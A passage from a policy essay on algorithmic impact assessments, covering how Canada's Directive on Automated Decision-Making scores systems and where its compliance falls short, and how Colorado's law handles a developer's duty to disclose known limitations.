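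Canada has the longest experience with a public version. Since April 2020, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete a questionnaire before they use a new system to make or support decisions about people, and to publish the results. The answers produce an impact score that places the system on one of four levels. A system that scores above 50 percent of the maximum reaches the third level, where a person must make the final decision.

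Precautions can lower the level. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the points available for measures such as consultation and data checks gets 15 percent off its impact score. A system at 54 percent then falls to about 46 percent and the second level, where software may decide alone. The system affects people in the same way as before, but the department no longer needs a human to make the decision. This would be reasonable if the precautions prevented more mistakes than a reviewer would, but the questionnaire mostly records what the department has done or plans to do rather than how often the system is wrong.

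Evidence on compliance is patchy. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, and her colleagues listed 303 automated tools that Canadian government agencies had used or tried. By then the federal government had published fewer than 30 impact assessments. Most of the gap may be consistent with the directive, because many of the tools were chatbots, research projects or older systems that it did not cover. But outsiders cannot easily tell which of the missing assessments it required. Canada's immigration department began using software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018 but did not publish an assessment until 2022, after officials had used the software to process a great many applications.

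Assessments cannot replace individual rights. No test before launch would reveal that a missed payment on one applicant's record belongs to someone else, but she can spot the error at once. A legislature should therefore want both. An assessment, like an entry in a public register, should include error rates that an outside body has checked.

Colorado has kept only a small part of this. Developers must tell deployers about a system's "known limitations", but the statute does not require them to look for any. If a lending model has a problem with young applicants, its developer has to disclose the problem only if testing has revealed it. The attorney general's draft rules would also make developers describe their testing, so a bank could at least see when a developer had done none.
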